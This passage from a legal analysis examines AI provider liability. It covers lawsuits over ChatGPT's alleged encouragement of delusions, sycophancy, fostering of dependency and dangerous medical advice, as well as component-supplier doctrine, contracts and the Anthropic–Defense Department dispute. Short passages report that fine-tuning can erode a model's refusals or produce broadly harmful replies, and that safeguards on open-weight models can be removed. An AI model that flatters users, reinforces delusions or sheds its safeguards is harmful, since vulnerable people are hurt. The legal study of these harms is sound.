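Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in 2025, and his family sued OpenAI that August. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), published by a University of Minnesota law journal, describes the family's strict liability claim that ChatGPT was defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. According to the article, courts are unlikely to accept this claim because they have usually treated software as a service.

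Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI says ChatGPT did not cause Raine's death and had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also says he told ChatGPT that he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. If a jury decides that ChatGPT did not contribute to his death, OpenAI will win whether ChatGPT is a product or a service.

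The evidence could also help the family. A chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and still write something dangerous in another message. Raine's history may suggest other causes, but he disclosed it to ChatGPT, so the family can argue that the system had the information it needed to respond to him with more care.

In February 2026 a judge placed *Raine* and 11 other cases in a coordinated proceeding. San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) combines his order with the petition that led to it. The petitioners allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to foster dependency. They point to its memory of intimate details, its humanlike manner, its tendency to agree with users, its efforts to prolong conversations and its constant availability.

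Despite the order's title, the judge did not find that ChatGPT is a product. He paused the cases until another judge could take charge of them, and did not rule on the claims. The petitioners had used a different name, "ChatGPT Psychological Harm Litigation". OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its filings in the proceeding, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

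Two of the suits against OpenAI arose from the same deaths. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. According to the complaints, ChatGPT had for months confirmed his delusion that his family was spying on him. Adams's executor sued in state court, and that case is now part of the coordinated proceeding. Soelberg's estate sued in federal court.

In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused OpenAI's request to dismiss or pause the federal case. OpenAI had argued that the state case covered the same issues. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that he saw a difference between encouraging a user to harm himself and encouraging him to harm someone else. OpenAI might have known of one risk but not the other, which would affect whether it should have given a warning. The ruling allowed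 the case to go ahead in federal court but did not decide whether ChatGPT was a product or had caused either death.

Adams's claim is closer to the cyclist's, since it does not depend on her having used ChatGPT herself. A court that allowed it would have to decide what a provider owes people its users hurt. OpenAI has raised a free speech defense in another such suit, over the Florida State University shooting. In October 2026 a victim's widow responded that the First Amendment did not protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

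Other plaintiffs blame ChatGPT's medical advice. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a pastor's claim that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive.

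These cases will test Conway's distinction more than *Garcia* did, because the alleged harm came directly from the content of the advice. The parents also say that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence. That comparison may persuade a jury that OpenAI should have taken more care, but it fits poorly with a product claim, because doctors provide a service and patients who sue them over bad advice normally have to prove negligence.

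State governments are relying more on what OpenAI told the public. Florida sued the company in June 2026, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced separate suits on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents. The states also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. Their examples of harm include dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions and poor tax advice. Iowa added a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents.

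A state can prove that a company misled consumers without proving that it sold a product. In *Garcia*, Conway also let a claim under Florida's deceptive practices law proceed, partly because characters allegedly insisted they were real people. Such claims could succeed even if every court decided that chatbots were services. But they depend on what a company said or led people to believe, so a provider that made no promises about drug advice would be harder to sue this way.

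### A provider behind another company's application

Nearly all of these AI cases concern a company's own chatbot, for practical reasons. A grieving family can see the name ChatGPT on a phone and read the saved conversations. Someone injured through a deployer's application may not know which provider's model it uses, and will probably sue the deployer first. Consumer chatbots also attract the long, intimate conversations that feature in most of the current suits, whereas the woman with the muscle relaxant had only a single exchange.

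The difference affects what a provider that only supplies a model can learn from the rulings. Character Technologies developed both its model and its app, so Conway did not have to divide faults in the two between separate companies, although she let a claim against Google as a component supplier proceed. The age checks, content settings and reporting tools that Garcia wanted belong mainly to the app. In the health-advice example, the six-person firm would choose such features, so a ruling that leaving them out is a design defect would count against the firm more than the provider.

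Some of the alleged defects come with the model. If training makes a model agree with a user's delusions, it may do so in a deployer's application too. The coordinated plaintiffs' complaint about ChatGPT's agreeable manner could therefore apply to a supplier, but their complaint about its memory might not, since a deployer can decide what its application stores. A system prompt can also make a model more or less agreeable, so a court would need evidence of how the model behaves with and without the deployer's instructions to decide whose design had failed.

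The arguments in the state suits would be harder to apply to the six-person firm's provider. OpenAI advertised ChatGPT to the people who used it, but the firm's customers may never have seen a statement from the provider. If the provider misled anyone about the model's safety, it more likely misled the firm than the firm's customers.

A case about advertising is closer to a supplier's position. In *Bouck v. Meta* (March 2026), the plaintiffs alleged that scammers had used Meta's generative AI tools to create advertisements for a fraudulent investment. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, explain why a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the claims under Section 230. He gave the example of scammers who ask for an advertisement promising huge weekly returns and receive one that also appeals to people living from pay cheque to pay cheque. He reasoned that the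 scammers had not written that appeal and that "it was all Meta".

Baran and colleagues contrast this with tools that only help an advertisement reach more people, for which companies have kept their immunity. They also point out that the judge went further than he needed to by accepting that Meta might have created the scammers' advertisements, when he could have said that it had contributed to them. Unlike a company that only assists a fraud, the creator of a false advertisement can be liable under federal advertising law without any intent to deceive.

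Other judges may be moving the same way. *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (Munger, Tolles & Olson, 2026) summarises an article in which two of the firm's lawyers say courts are growing more reluctant to apply Section 230 in generative AI cases, at least when companies seek early dismissal.

In *Bouck*, scammers stood between Meta's model and the people harmed, as the six-person firm stands between the provider and the cyclist. If other courts accept the judge's reasoning, a provider will not gain immunity just because a deployer's software sent the prompt. The comparison is imperfect, because Meta also displayed the advertisements on its own platforms, while the provider had no direct dealings with the cyclist. The ruling also concerned only a defence, so she would still have to prove her claim.

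## Who in the supply chain can prevent the harm

If the cyclist sues both the provider and the six-person firm, each company will probably argue that the other was better placed to prevent the accident. Judges have heard similar arguments from companies that sold car seats or asbestos to other manufacturers. To decide whether such a supplier is liable, judges mainly consider whether the part or material was itself sound, what the buyer knew about it, and how much the supplier helped design the finished product.

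### Car seats, silicone and asbestos

Under section 5 of the 1998 Restatement, a component supplier is liable if its part was defective and the defect caused the harm. A supplier of a sound part can be liable only if it substantially participated in integrating the part into the product's design, and that integration created the defect that caused the harm. In *Bearint v. Johnson Controls* (2006), a federal court in Florida held that a company did not substantially participate just by designing car seats with Saturn, the carmaker. The court noted that most components have to work inside a finished product, so some cooperation is normal.

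Plaintiff Magazine's *Appellate Reports* quotes the Restatement's reason for protecting suppliers of sound parts. Without that protection, a supplier would need enough expertise to review the decisions of the company already responsible for the whole product. This argument is stronger for a model provider with thousands of deployers than for a seat maker with a few large customers.

The California Supreme Court limited the component parts rule in *Ramos v. Brenntag* (2016). A foundry worker blamed his lung disease on metals and moulding materials that his employer had bought. The trial judge dismissed his suit under the rule, but the higher courts revived it (Justia, *Ramos v. Brenntag Specialties, Inc*, 2016). The Supreme Court held that the rule doesn't protect a supplier whose material itself injures someone when used as intended, without having become part of a different product (Lewis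 Brisbois, *Daily Blast June 23, 2016*, 2016).

A related rule protects bulk suppliers of raw materials. Midpage's *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc* (2016) lists *Artiglio v. General Electric* (1998) as an authority for it. General Electric had sold silicone to a breast implant maker, and a California appeals court held that it did not have to warn the patients because the silicone was not inherently dangerous, the buyer was sophisticated and substantially changed the material, and General Electric had little role in designing the implants.

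The supplier of a dangerous material may be able to rely on its customer to warn users. California adopted this sophisticated intermediary rule in *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016). According to Lewis Brisbois' *Daily Blast May 24, 2016* (2016), the supplier must either warn the buyer adequately or sell to a sophisticated buyer that it knows is aware, or should be aware, of the specific danger. The supplier must also reasonably rely on the buyer to pass suitable warnings on to users.

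Special Electric failed to meet these conditions. The company had brokered sales of South African asbestos to Johns-Manville, which put it into pipes (La Fetra, 2016, *California adopts sophisticated intermediary doctrine*). William Webb handled the pipes at work, developed mesothelioma and won $900,000 from Special Electric. The trial judge overturned the verdict, but the state's supreme court reinstated it because the company had not shown that it "actually and reasonably" relied on Johns-Manville to warn people like him (HarrisMartin, *Calif. Supreme Court Adopts Sophisticated Intermediary Doctrine*). Johns-Manville knew a great deal about asbestos in general, but nobody had proved that it knew how much more dangerous this type was.

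A provider would have the same difficulty with the six-person firm. The firm knows that chatbots make mistakes, but it may not know that this model confuses older and newer allergy tablets. Even a full warning to the firm would only answer a claim that the provider failed to warn, and the cyclist could still argue that the model itself was defective.

### Five versions of the health application

Suppose the firm uses an unchanged model through an API and adds almost nothing to the woman's question. In its tests, the provider has seen the confusion over allergy tablets, but it has not noticed that the firm is advising patients. The firm knows who its users are but has never heard of the confusion. Either company could have prevented the accident. The provider could have corrected the model for every customer at once, and the firm could have checked each answer against a drug database or paid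 a pharmacist to review it.

The provider's liability under the component parts rule would then depend on whether the model was defective in itself. The provider would argue that a general-purpose model is not defective just because it is unsafe for giving drug advice without supervision, just as an ordinary bolt is not defective because it fails in a jet engine. The cyclist could cite *Ramos* and say that the firm had added little more than a logo, so the model itself had caused the injury. That argument depends on what the provider intended the model for. A provider whose terms require a clinician to review medical advice has a reasonable answer, but a weaker one if it also advertises the model's scores on medical exams.

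In another version, the firm writes a system prompt that demands short, reassuring replies. Its staff know what the prompt says, and the provider receives it with every question, although probably nobody there reads it. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, suggest a way to find whose contribution caused the error. If the provider keeps a copy of the original model, an expert can run the question on it under standard conditions. They think it reasonable to blame the customisation if the original model behaves well.

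The provider's model can be at fault even when most of the danger seems to come from the deployer's prompt. Suppose a firm's prompt raises the model's rate of dangerous answers from three in 1,000 to 90, while the same prompt raises a rival model's rate only from three to five. The provider's model is then unusually easy to push into error. If the prompt just asks for short and friendly answers, as many deployers do, a court could call that weakness a defect in the component. Hacker and Holweg cite research showing that redundant wording alone can make a model's output much worse.

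If the model was sound and the prompt made the application dangerous, the firm, not the provider, would normally be liable. That could change if the provider's engineers had helped the firm write and test the prompt, although *Bearint* suggests that ordinary technical support would not be enough.

The firm might instead give the model access to its own library of medical leaflets. Hacker and Holweg describe an industrial system that uses outdated maintenance documents and so endangers workers. An outdated leaflet about allergy tablets would similarly be the firm's mistake, since the provider did not choose the documents.

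Fine-tuning changes the model itself. Suppose the firm trains the model on 5,000 cheerful conversations with customers, and the model then stops mentioning drowsiness. The firm chose the conversations, but it may not have expected them to affect safety. By 2023 researchers had found that fine-tuning on harmless material could make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, and found that about a fifth of its replies to a selected set of unrelated questions were harmful. A small firm could easily miss such a side effect if it tested only the behaviour it was trying to improve.

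Hacker and Holweg would have the provider test the original model on general benchmarks and publish the known risks, and have the firm test the adapted version on the questions its own customers ask. If the original model was sound when the provider supplied it, the component parts rule puts liability for the altered version on the firm. But a provider that sells fine-tuning through its API receives the training data, runs the training and serves the adapted model. The cyclist could call this substantial participation, or argue that the provider should have warned the firm to repeat safety tests after fine-tuning.

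The European directive and the Future of Life Institute's model bill each set their own threshold for when an alteration shifts responsibility. For both the AI Act and product liability, Hacker and Holweg propose a test that combines the amount of computing with a review of the new risks. This has a clear advantage over counting computing alone, because training on the firm's 5,000 conversations would take very little computing and could still make the model dangerous.

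In the last version, the firm uses an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. The firm may have removed them itself or downloaded a copy that a stranger had already altered. Either way, the provider has no log of the firm's use and cannot cut off its access. It could have acted only before release, by testing the model, documenting its limits and making the safeguards harder to remove.

There is some evidence that developers can build in more lasting safeguards. In 2025 researchers from EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute filtered material relevant to biological weapons out of a model's original training data. The model then resisted extensive attempts to teach it that material through fine-tuning. But this method works by leaving information out of the model, so it is poorly suited to information about sedatives, which a model needs in order to give health advice.

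Under the component parts rule, the provider would not usually be liable for a danger that someone else created by removing a safeguard. To hold the provider liable, the cyclist would have to show that the original model was already defective, perhaps because its safeguards were needlessly fragile. But the removal may have had nothing to do with the accident. If the original model would also have called the two tablets safe, the mistake was in the weights the provider released, and the provider could not blame whoever altered them.

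### The claim against Google

The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida applied the component parts rule to an AI supplier in *Garcia*. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas developed a conversational model called LaMDA at Google. According to Megan Garcia's complaint, Google refused to release the model in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and the two men left to found Character Technologies. In 2023 Google began supplying the new company with cloud computing and specialised chips. In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal to license Character Technologies' model and rehired both founders.

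Judge Conway held that Character.AI's similarity to LaMDA would not make Google a component supplier, because Google had made that technology public. She compared this to an earlier case in which a drug company did not become a component supplier when a generic manufacturer copied its label. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the design of Character.AI, and that the app could not have existed without Google's computing services. Conway found that these claims together were enough to allege that Google was a component supplier. Garcia alleged that the defect was the model's humanlike manner, which had led Sewell Setzer to read too much into its words.

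Conway also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. To win on it, Garcia would have to prove that Google actually knew the company was distributing a defective product and gave it substantial help. Carelessness about warning signs would not be enough. Conway relied on allegations that Google's researchers had reported the dangers of its models. She distinguished *Taamneh*, in which Twitter had offered terrorists the same service as everyone else, because Google had allegedly tailored its services to Character Technologies' needs.

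Google denied the account behind both claims. In Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, a spokesperson said the company had not created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it". *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, adds that Conway could not yet consider whether either company had fixed the problems after 2021. Evidence of fixes might have defeated the claim about Google's knowledge, but the case settled first.

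The reasoning on computing services is hard to reconcile with *Bearint*, in which designing the seats with the carmaker did not count as substantial participation. Every large model needs chips, so a court that treated supplying the necessary computing as participation could hold a cloud company liable for almost any AI application. The allegations that Google contributed technology to the design are a firmer basis for liability.

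An ordinary model provider faces less risk from the aiding claim than Google did. It offers its API to the public on standard terms and may never have spoken to the six-person firm, so a plaintiff would find it very hard to prove actual knowledge. The component claim is a greater risk. Garcia's lawyers had to establish that Google supplied part of the app, whereas nobody would dispute that the provider's model is part of the health application.

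### Blaming the machine or its user

A company might also say that nobody in the chain caused the harm because the AI acted on its own. A California law, AB 316, has barred that defence since January 2026. The law applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the AI, so neither the provider nor the firm could use that defence against the cyclist. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025) quotes Krell, who wrote the law, calling it a "simple but powerful guardrail".

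The California rule is simple, but it may not change many results. FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* shows that defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability and argue that others were at fault. A provider can therefore argue that nobody could have foreseen the answer about the allergy tablet, which comes close to saying that the model acted by itself. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst's view that many AI errors are unforeseeable unless people can understand how the system works. But a provider that has already recorded similar mistakes cannot easily claim that the next one was unforeseeable.

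Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, gives a reason to reject the defence altogether. People choose a model's training goal and data, write its instructions, ask it questions and decide whether to correct it after release. He would trace these choices and divide responsibility according to how specific each party's intention was and how foreseeable the harm was. His account fits a company that trains a chatbot to keep lonely users talking. It is less helpful in the allergy tablet case, because everyone in the chain intended the woman to get a correct answer. Foreseeability would have to decide most of that case, and Hilbert accepts that the law still lacks a good way to set each party's share.

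The shares of fault matter most when one company cannot pay. Suppose a California jury in a negligence case awards the cyclist $25,000 for medical bills and lost wages and $15,000 for pain. It assigns 70% of the fault to the firm, which is insolvent, and 30% to the provider. California law would make the provider pay all of the $25,000 but only 30% of the $15,000, or $29,500 in total. The cyclist would not recover the other $10,500.

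In *Amazon v. Perplexity* (August 2026), the Ninth Circuit treated the user of an AI shopping agent as the one who accessed Amazon's computers. Amazon had sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, over the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser, which can shop on Amazon. In March, a district judge blocked the agent, reasoning that Amazon had withdrawn its permission even though the users had given theirs (Harvard JOLT Digest). The Ninth Circuit lifted that order. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's description of the agent as "a tool, not a person". In September, the court refused Amazon's request to change the result (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

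The agent's technical design mattered to the ruling. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that the agent sends pictures of the page from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions. The user's browser then contacts Amazon, and Perplexity's servers never do. The law firm advises other AI companies to avoid direct connections to the websites their agents visit. A court might therefore rule differently on an agent that ran entirely on a provider's servers, even if it took the same steps for the same customer.

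The decision offers little guidance on who could prevent an injury, since Perplexity's servers still determined the agent's actions. The judges were interpreting a law that also carries criminal penalties, and they worried about exposing ordinary users to prosecution. They expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort. If the health application had an agent that ordered the wrong tablets from a pharmacy's website, the woman might be the person who accessed the site, but that alone would not make her to blame for the choice of tablets.

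### Logs and indemnities

The provider might be able to tell from the text passing through its API that the firm is running a medical service, but not whether a pharmacist reviews the answers before users see them. The woman may not mention that she is about to drive. If the firm buys the model through a cloud company that runs it separately, the provider may not see the text at all.

The provider also sees activity across many customers, which no deployer can. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Hilbert calculates is 630,000 people a week, given 900 million users. These figures are for OpenAI's own chatbot, but a provider could look for dangerous drug advice across its API in a similar way. The six-person firm might see one such case a month and never notice a pattern.

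In 2025 OpenAI usually kept API text for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and approved customers could arrange for it to keep none. This protects patients' privacy, but the provider may have deleted its record of the answer by the time the cyclist has found a lawyer and learned which model the application used. The firm's own records could then be the only evidence of what the model wrote.

Contracts usually shift the cost of an accident towards the deployer. OpenAI's 2023 business terms, for example, included an indemnity, a promise by customers to cover outsiders' claims arising from the customers' own applications. They also generally limited what OpenAI owed a customer to the fees paid over the previous 12 months. Under such terms, if the firm had paid $6,000 in fees over that period and the cyclist won $40,000 from it, the firm could recover at most $6,000 from the provider.

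Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026), by the lawyer Lena Kempe, advises AI companies to go further after the ruling on Google by forbidding customers to modify models or use them in high-risk fields such as mental health. It also suggests requiring customers to report any use outside the agreement and to cover lawsuits that arise from their own modifications or high-risk uses.

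An indemnity is worth only as much as the customer can pay. One from a large hospital group would protect a provider well against the group's mistakes, but a firm of six people might go bankrupt after one serious injury. The provider would then have to pay its own share, and perhaps some of the firm's. Courts also tend to require very clear wording before they let a company pass on the cost of its own negligence.

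Restrictions on use can also count against the provider. A term that requires a clinician to review drug advice is evidence that the provider foresaw the danger of unreviewed advice. Kempe's reporting clause would require the firm to tell the provider if it had no clinician, and the provider could then no longer say that it did not know the advice was going unreviewed.

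## Whether a provider can owe both service and refusal

The six-person firm has no clinician to check its answers, so reasonable care may require a provider to turn it away, but a duty to serve would forbid that. How badly the two duties conflict depends on how far a carrier is allowed to judge what its customers are doing.

### Any lawful use, with or without exceptions

In the strongest version of common carriage, the law is the only limit on what a customer may do with the service. The blogger vrypan compares AI models to the telephone network and argues that providers may charge whatever the market will bear, but that paying customers may use the answers for any lawful purpose, including distillation. The blogger accepts that prices would probably rise, because a provider that sold answers below cost would be subsidising its future competitors.

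Few laws forbid asking questions, so this rule would leave a provider little room to refuse. Someone may lawfully ask how a virus could become more contagious or how much of a drug is fatal. Whether the question is part of a crime usually depends on the person's intention, which the provider can't see. If the rule covered a model's answers as well as access to the model, the provider would also have to undo much of the training that makes the model decline dangerous requests. The provider could then be liable for an answer the law forced it to give, unless the legislature granted it immunity.

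The weaker proposal, Ramzanali and Rajan's neutrality rule, makes exceptions for unlawful activity, fraud, security risks and the AI efforts of adversary nations. Under their draft statute, a provider need not serve a company that a foreign adversary controls or that appears on federal sanctions or security lists. The clause on misuse contains a drafting mistake. It states that nothing in the law requires a provider to "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity". Read literally, the clause excuses a provider from stopping a fraudster but does not permit it to refuse to serve one. A court could still find the refusal lawful, since the draft bans only unjust or unreasonable discrimination, but Congress would do better to correct the clause.

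Even a corrected clause would not cover the six-person firm, which is careless but not malicious. Negligence law can hold a supplier liable for giving something dangerous to a person it knows is likely to misuse it, even through inexperience. The provider could satisfy both duties by publishing a condition that every business offering drug advice must have a clinician review that advice. A firm without a clinician would then be in a different situation from a firm with one. The condition would also have to apply to the provider's own health application, or it would become a way to hold back competitors.

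Refusals trained into a model cause less difficulty under the weaker proposal. A model that won't explain how to make nerve gas won't explain it to anyone, so no customer gets worse treatment than another. Service and refusal conflict more when the provider has to decide which customers to trust.

### A rival, a laboratory and a threatening user

A rival's coding tool is the easiest case because it is no more dangerous than the provider's own, so reasonable care gives the provider no reason to refuse it. Ramzanali and Wheeler would not let a provider cut off a customer for competing with it. But the provider may describe a commercial decision as a security measure, most likely by accusing the rival of distillation. A regulator could ask for records to support the accusation, since programmers tend to send requests about their own projects, while a company copying a model may send large numbers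 of systematic prompts across many subjects. The regulator could also check whether the provider had cut off customers with the same pattern that did not compete with it.

A laboratory that studies how influenza spreads between mammals is a harder case. Its work is lawful, so the strong rule would give it the answers it needs, but anyone pretending to be a laboratory could get them too. The weaker rule requires only equal treatment, so a provider could comply by refusing everybody, including the laboratory.

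The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had a similar problem in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's mission.

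A small university laboratory may be harder to identify than the CDC and not important enough for the provider to negotiate with. The provider could help it by publishing conditions for fuller access, such as proof of the institution's identity, a list of named users and approval from a biosafety committee. An equal-access duty would then let any laboratory that met the conditions demand the same access as the provider's research partners. The conditions would still exclude some honest scientists whose institutions have no such committee, and the provider would have to watch for stolen accounts.

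The third case is a user whose messages suggest that he is planning violence. The main problem is evidence. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's ten million users are planning an attack, and a detector catches 90 of them but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other users. It would flag about 10,000 innocent people, so fewer than one in 100 flagged users would be dangerous. A provider could reasonably suspend the flagged accounts for a day while its staff read the messages. It should need much stronger evidence before it closes an account permanently or calls the police.

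### The order to keep an account suspended

In April 2026 a San Francisco court became involved in a decision of this kind. The plaintiff, suing as Jane Doe, is the woman who says OpenAI restored her stalker's account and did nothing about her report of his harassment. She alleges that the man, her former boyfriend, used ChatGPT to write false clinical reports that portrayed her as abusive and dangerous, and sent them to her family, friends and colleagues. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports her claim that OpenAI's automated system flagged his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" in August 2025, but an employee decided the suspension was a mistake. Her lawyers add, in *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut Off ChatGPT Access*, that OpenAI had upheld the ban on appeal the day before it restored his access.

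Police arrested the man in January 2026, and he faced four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him incompetent to stand trial. According to the lawsuit, he then left a mental health facility because of a procedural failure by the state.

OpenAI says it suspended his account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation. Doe sued the next day. On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep the account suspended until a 6 May hearing on a longer injunction, and to give her lawyers his chat logs by 17 April. Because OpenAI had already suspended the account, the order stopped it from restoring access but did not make it remove a user it wanted to keep.

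The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner's delusions* reports that Doe had also asked for OpenAI to prevent her ex-partner from opening new accounts and to tell her if he tried to use ChatGPT. Her lawsuit also seeks an order to stop OpenAI from offering therapy through ChatGPT, which would affect every user.

A court order removes the conflict for the provider, since even a carrier must obey it, and the neutrality draft makes an exception for complying with one. But a judge can act only when somebody brings a case, and Doe knew about the danger because the man had threatened her. The process also has to be fair to the man whose account is at stake, so he should have a chance to oppose a ban. Doe's *Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026) names OpenAI's companies and its chief executive, Sam Altman, as defendants, but not him. In *Packingham v. North Carolina*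 (2017), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a law that kept registered sex offenders off social media, and a long ban from a widely used chatbot might raise a similar objection.

OpenAI's internal appeal, as Doe's lawyers describe it, had the opposite weakness, because the company heard from the man who wanted his account back but not from the woman he was allegedly harassing.

### Chlorine, robocalls and bank accounts

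Companies in some other industries already have to serve the public while refusing some customers. American railroads must carry chlorine and other poisonous cargo on reasonable request. In *Akron, Canton & Youngstown Railroad v. ICC* (1979), a federal appeals court held that railroads could not refuse radioactive material as too dangerous if the shipment met federal safety rules. In 2009 Union Pacific tried to avoid quoting rates for long chlorine shipments by arguing that the buyers could find chlorine closer to home. The Surface Transportation Board, which regulates railroads, ruled that Union Pacific had to quote the rates.

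This arrangement is workable because a railroad doesn't have to decide what is safe. Federal rules specify the tank cars and labels, the shipper must declare the contents, and the railroad can turn away a shipment that breaks the rules. Railroads complain mainly that they may have to pay for a disaster involving cargo they could not refuse. In 2005, a Norfolk Southern train crashed in Graniteville, South Carolina, and the chlorine that escaped killed nine people. Model providers could also complain that no agency has sorted prompts into hazard classes and that a customer can claim any purpose.

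Telephone companies once had very little freedom to block calls because the FCC generally considered blocking an unjust practice. The FCC relaxed its position as illegal automated calls multiplied. In 2017 it let companies block calls that appeared to come from numbers that could not be genuine, such as unassigned ones. In 2019 it let them use software to block probable nuisance calls by default, as long as customers could opt out. Congress then passed a law that led to compulsory checks on whether callers' numbers are genuine. In the same law, Congress also told the FCC to protect companies that block a call by mistake despite taking reasonable care. Callers can dispute a block free of charge, and the company must give them a status update within 24 hours.

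Hospitals and debt collectors still complain about blocked calls, but the system lets phone companies block calls and gives callers a quick way to object. The software relies on phone numbers and calling patterns, so no one has to listen to the conversation. A model provider could copy the appeal process and the protection for honest mistakes, but it could seldom judge whether a request is dangerous without reading it.

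Banks have found it harder to combine service and refusal. American banks must identify their customers, watch for money laundering and report suspicious transactions to the government, and they may not tell customers about these reports. TD Bank agreed in 2024 to pay about $3 billion over failures to prevent money laundering. Closing an innocent customer's account costs a bank far less, so banks have a strong reason to close doubtful accounts. They often cannot tell the customer why. Charities, gun dealers and political groups have accused banks of treating them unfairly.

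American law does not balance this pressure with a general duty to offer bank accounts. In January 2021 a federal regulator completed a rule that would have required the largest banks to assess each customer's risk instead of refusing whole industries, but the rule never took effect. In August 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to act against account closures based on politics or religion.

The European Union imposes both duties on banks. People who live there legally have a right to a basic bank account, but a bank must refuse if opening one would break money-laundering rules. It must then explain how to complain and give its reasons in writing, unless giving them would break those rules or endanger security.

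A provider that paid heavily for every dangerous answer and nothing for a wrongful refusal would have the same incentives as an American bank. It would probably turn away the influenza laboratory, and might turn away every small firm that wanted to give health advice. The law could reduce the risk of wrongful refusals by requiring written reasons and a fast appeal to someone outside the company. Speed would matter even more to a deployer in Windsurf's position than to most bank customers. A regulator could let the provider suspend a customer immediately in an emergency but require it to justify the suspension within a day or two.

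### The Defense Department's demand for all lawful uses

The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, has demanded for itself much the same right that vrypan wants for every customer. Defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, and in autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept a contract term allowing it to use Claude "for all lawful uses". The US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in August 2026. Anthropic's terms for the department permitted offensive cyber operations but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two bans.

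Anthropic objected to the use of Claude for autonomous warfare because it thought Claude could not yet do this reliably, which is the kind of judgment a careful manufacturer makes about its product. Its objection to surveillance was that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. A rule that permits every lawful use relies on legislatures having already dealt with the danger.

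The restrictions were only promises in a contract. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model that the department was running.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would exclude it from defence work as a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. That 1950 law lets the president make companies accept and prioritise orders for national defence. It also protects them from liability for damages that result from obeying, which partly addresses the objection that a supplier should not be liable for service it could not refuse.

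Anthropic did not agree, and Hegseth chose to exclude it. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Hegseth then formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts, which reached opposite results.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and given it no chance to respond beforehand. She struck down one of the two designations. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's concern about "overly constrained AI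 models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Judge Lin had found that Anthropic could not shut down a deployed model, although a model could still refuse a task because of its training.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The department has largely moved to other suppliers. In *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, Constantin (2026) reports that 90% of its classified AI workload had left Anthropic by September.

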